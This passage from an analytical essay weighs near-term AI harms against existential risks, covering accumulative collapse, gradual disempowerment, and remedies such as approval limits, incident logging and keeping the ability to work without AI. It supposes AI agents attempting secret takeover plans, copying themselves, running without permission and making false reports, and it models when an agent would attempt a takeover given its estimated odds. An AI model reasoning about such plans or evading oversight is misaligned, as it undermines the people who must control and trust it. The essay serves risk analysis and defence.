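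Participants in the experiments read a few headlines once, so the results can't show the effects of years of news coverage. The experiments also measured individual opinions, and a person can rate two dangers as serious without choosing between them, while a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding in 2023, as worry about extinction spread, but nobody knows how much these organisations would have received if fewer people had been worried.

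Extinction also seems to be a poor subject for a public campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation and that concern rises when messages focus on closer harms, such as lost jobs. If so, such warnings are unlikely to have drawn much public attention away from other issues, and the distraction claim is weak as applied to public opinion. The claim remains largely untested for institutions, but researchers could test it by comparing how regulators and funders have divided their budgets over time.

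### Whether unreliable systems are safer

Current agents make errors even on tasks like booking a flight, which is some reason to doubt that they could take over the world. Small errors do the most damage to long plans. By the earlier calculation, if each step has a 2% chance of error, a secret plan of 100 steps that any error would ruin succeeds only 13% of the time.

A related argument concerns AI systems' aims rather than their skill. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that a system which isn't a coherent agent can tend to bring about an outcome without doing everything that would help. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm but does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it. If AI systems pursue their aims this loosely, the argument from instrumental convergence is much weaker.

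But unreliable systems cause more accidents. In the example, halving the error rate to 1% would halve the number of ordinary mistakes, but the secret plan would succeed 37% of the time, nearly three times as often as before. Making agents more reliable reduces one danger and increases the other, unless developers also make sure the agents wouldn't attempt such plans. The number of accidents also depends on how much people use the agents. If the error rate halves and use grows tenfold, there will be five times as many accidents.

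The unreliability of AI systems does little to protect against a takeover either. Agents can check their work and try again, and the group that attacked Hugging Face broke in despite days of wasted effort. The AI systems that companies use to monitor agents also make mistakes.

An agent that misjudges its chances might also attempt something that a more accurate agent would put off. In the earlier example, an agent tries to take over only if it thinks its chance of success is above 47%. If its true chance is 10% but it estimates 60%, it will try and probably fail. The failed attempt could do serious damage, but it would also warn people while they could still respond. A more reliable agent with the same aims would wait, so people would not get that warning.

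### How smaller harms could add up to a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) rejects the usual separation of social harms from existential risks. In the familiar "decisive" risk, a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe. In the "accumulative" risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, when AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this is fatal by itself, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people no longer trust one another or their governments enough to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow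 into larger wars.

Resilience matters because one failure can cause others. Suppose each failure in a network of banks, power stations and hospitals causes R further failures on average. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to 1/(1 − R) failures in total, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or above, the chain may never stop. Harms that raise R from 0.5 to 0.9 might hardly be noticeable in normal times, but they would make the next crisis five times as large.

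One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can become global, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence that such a crisis would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulations. Until someone builds them, nobody can say how likely such a collapse is.

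It is easier to defend the more modest claim that existing AI could increase existential risks from other sources. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways this could happen. On this view, AI could matter a great deal just by making a nuclear war or a pandemic somewhat more likely or harder to manage.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that may involve no collapse. They start by observing that economies and governments serve people partly because these institutions depend on them. People vote and choose what to buy, but they also do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

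If AI did nearly all the work better and more cheaply than people, firms and governments would no longer depend on people's labor. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. People would have less to bargain with when they went on strike or protested. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone, because each firm and government would be responding to its own incentives.

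Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but lose influence. For instance, if the economy grew tenfold while the share of resources that people controlled fell from 100% to 20%, they would have twice as much as before but would no longer decide how most resources were used. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

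Institutions might correct one another. For example, governments could tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on the state just when the state had stopped depending on them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens (pieces of text) that AI models process, compares such a state to those that live off oil. The comparison has some force, since Saudi citizens are fairly well off but can't vote their rulers out. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes won't necessarily ignore them.

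*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the simplest objection, that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. This protects them as long as their votes change what happens, but people can keep formal authority after losing influence. British laws still require the monarch's assent, for example, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real people form movements, fight back and change course. This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth, unnoticed decline, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

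People may also have time to respond. According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a gradual danger becomes easier to understand as it develops, and well-aligned AI could help people manage it and even increase their control. That is probably true of the early stages. But the people with the strongest reason to object would be those who had lost their jobs, and their bargaining power would keep shrinking. How much time they had to respond would depend on how quickly AI replaced them.

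The first step of the argument has hardly begun, since people still do most paid work and the evidence of AI's effects on jobs mostly concerns young people in some office occupations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a smaller version of the problem in real conversations with chatbots, where relying on AI can distort people's view of reality or lead them to make choices that don't reflect their values. It also suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. During that stage, people who work well with AI would keep their influence, so average employment and pay could look good while many people were becoming worse off.

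### Remedies for one concern and for both

Some remedies help with only one of these problems. For example, better protection for a model's weights makes it harder for a rogue agent to copy itself, while wage subsidies might help a graduate looking for a job. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of advanced AI development for decisive risks, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, many separate bodies would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

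Remedies can also work against each other. *Position* recommends its token tax partly as protection against disempowerment, and argues that governments should pass it while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. Yet Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI would have little reason to listen to its people. They still propose taxing AI revenue, but regard measures that limit AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. Much would depend on whether citizens had a legal right to the money that no government could easily withdraw.

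Limits on what agents can do without approval help with both near-term harms and long-term catastrophic risks. If an agent needs approval to delete shared files, move money or use a company's passwords, it can do less damage by mistake and would have more difficulty starting a rogue deployment. The same rule matters in war. But approval is only useful if the person giving it has the time and information to refuse, which is in doubt in the Minab case.

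Detailed records of what agents do and a duty to report serious incidents would also help with both near-term harms and long-term catastrophic risks. Investigators need the records to find out why an agent made a false report, and companies need them to notice agents running without permission. If companies shared their incident reports, outsiders could see whether small failures were becoming more frequent or starting to trigger one another. Kulveit and colleagues would add measures of human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

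Perhaps the most useful remedy is to keep the ability to manage without AI. A hospital that can run for a week with its AI systems switched off is safer in an ordinary breakdown. It can also keep running if it has to shut down a system that has started to misbehave, and its staff could take back decisions if they had delegated too many. This requires people who know how to do the work, so hospitals and firms would have to keep training beginners even where AI was cheaper. Governments might have to require that training or pay for it, just as they require banks to hold more reserves than they would choose to.
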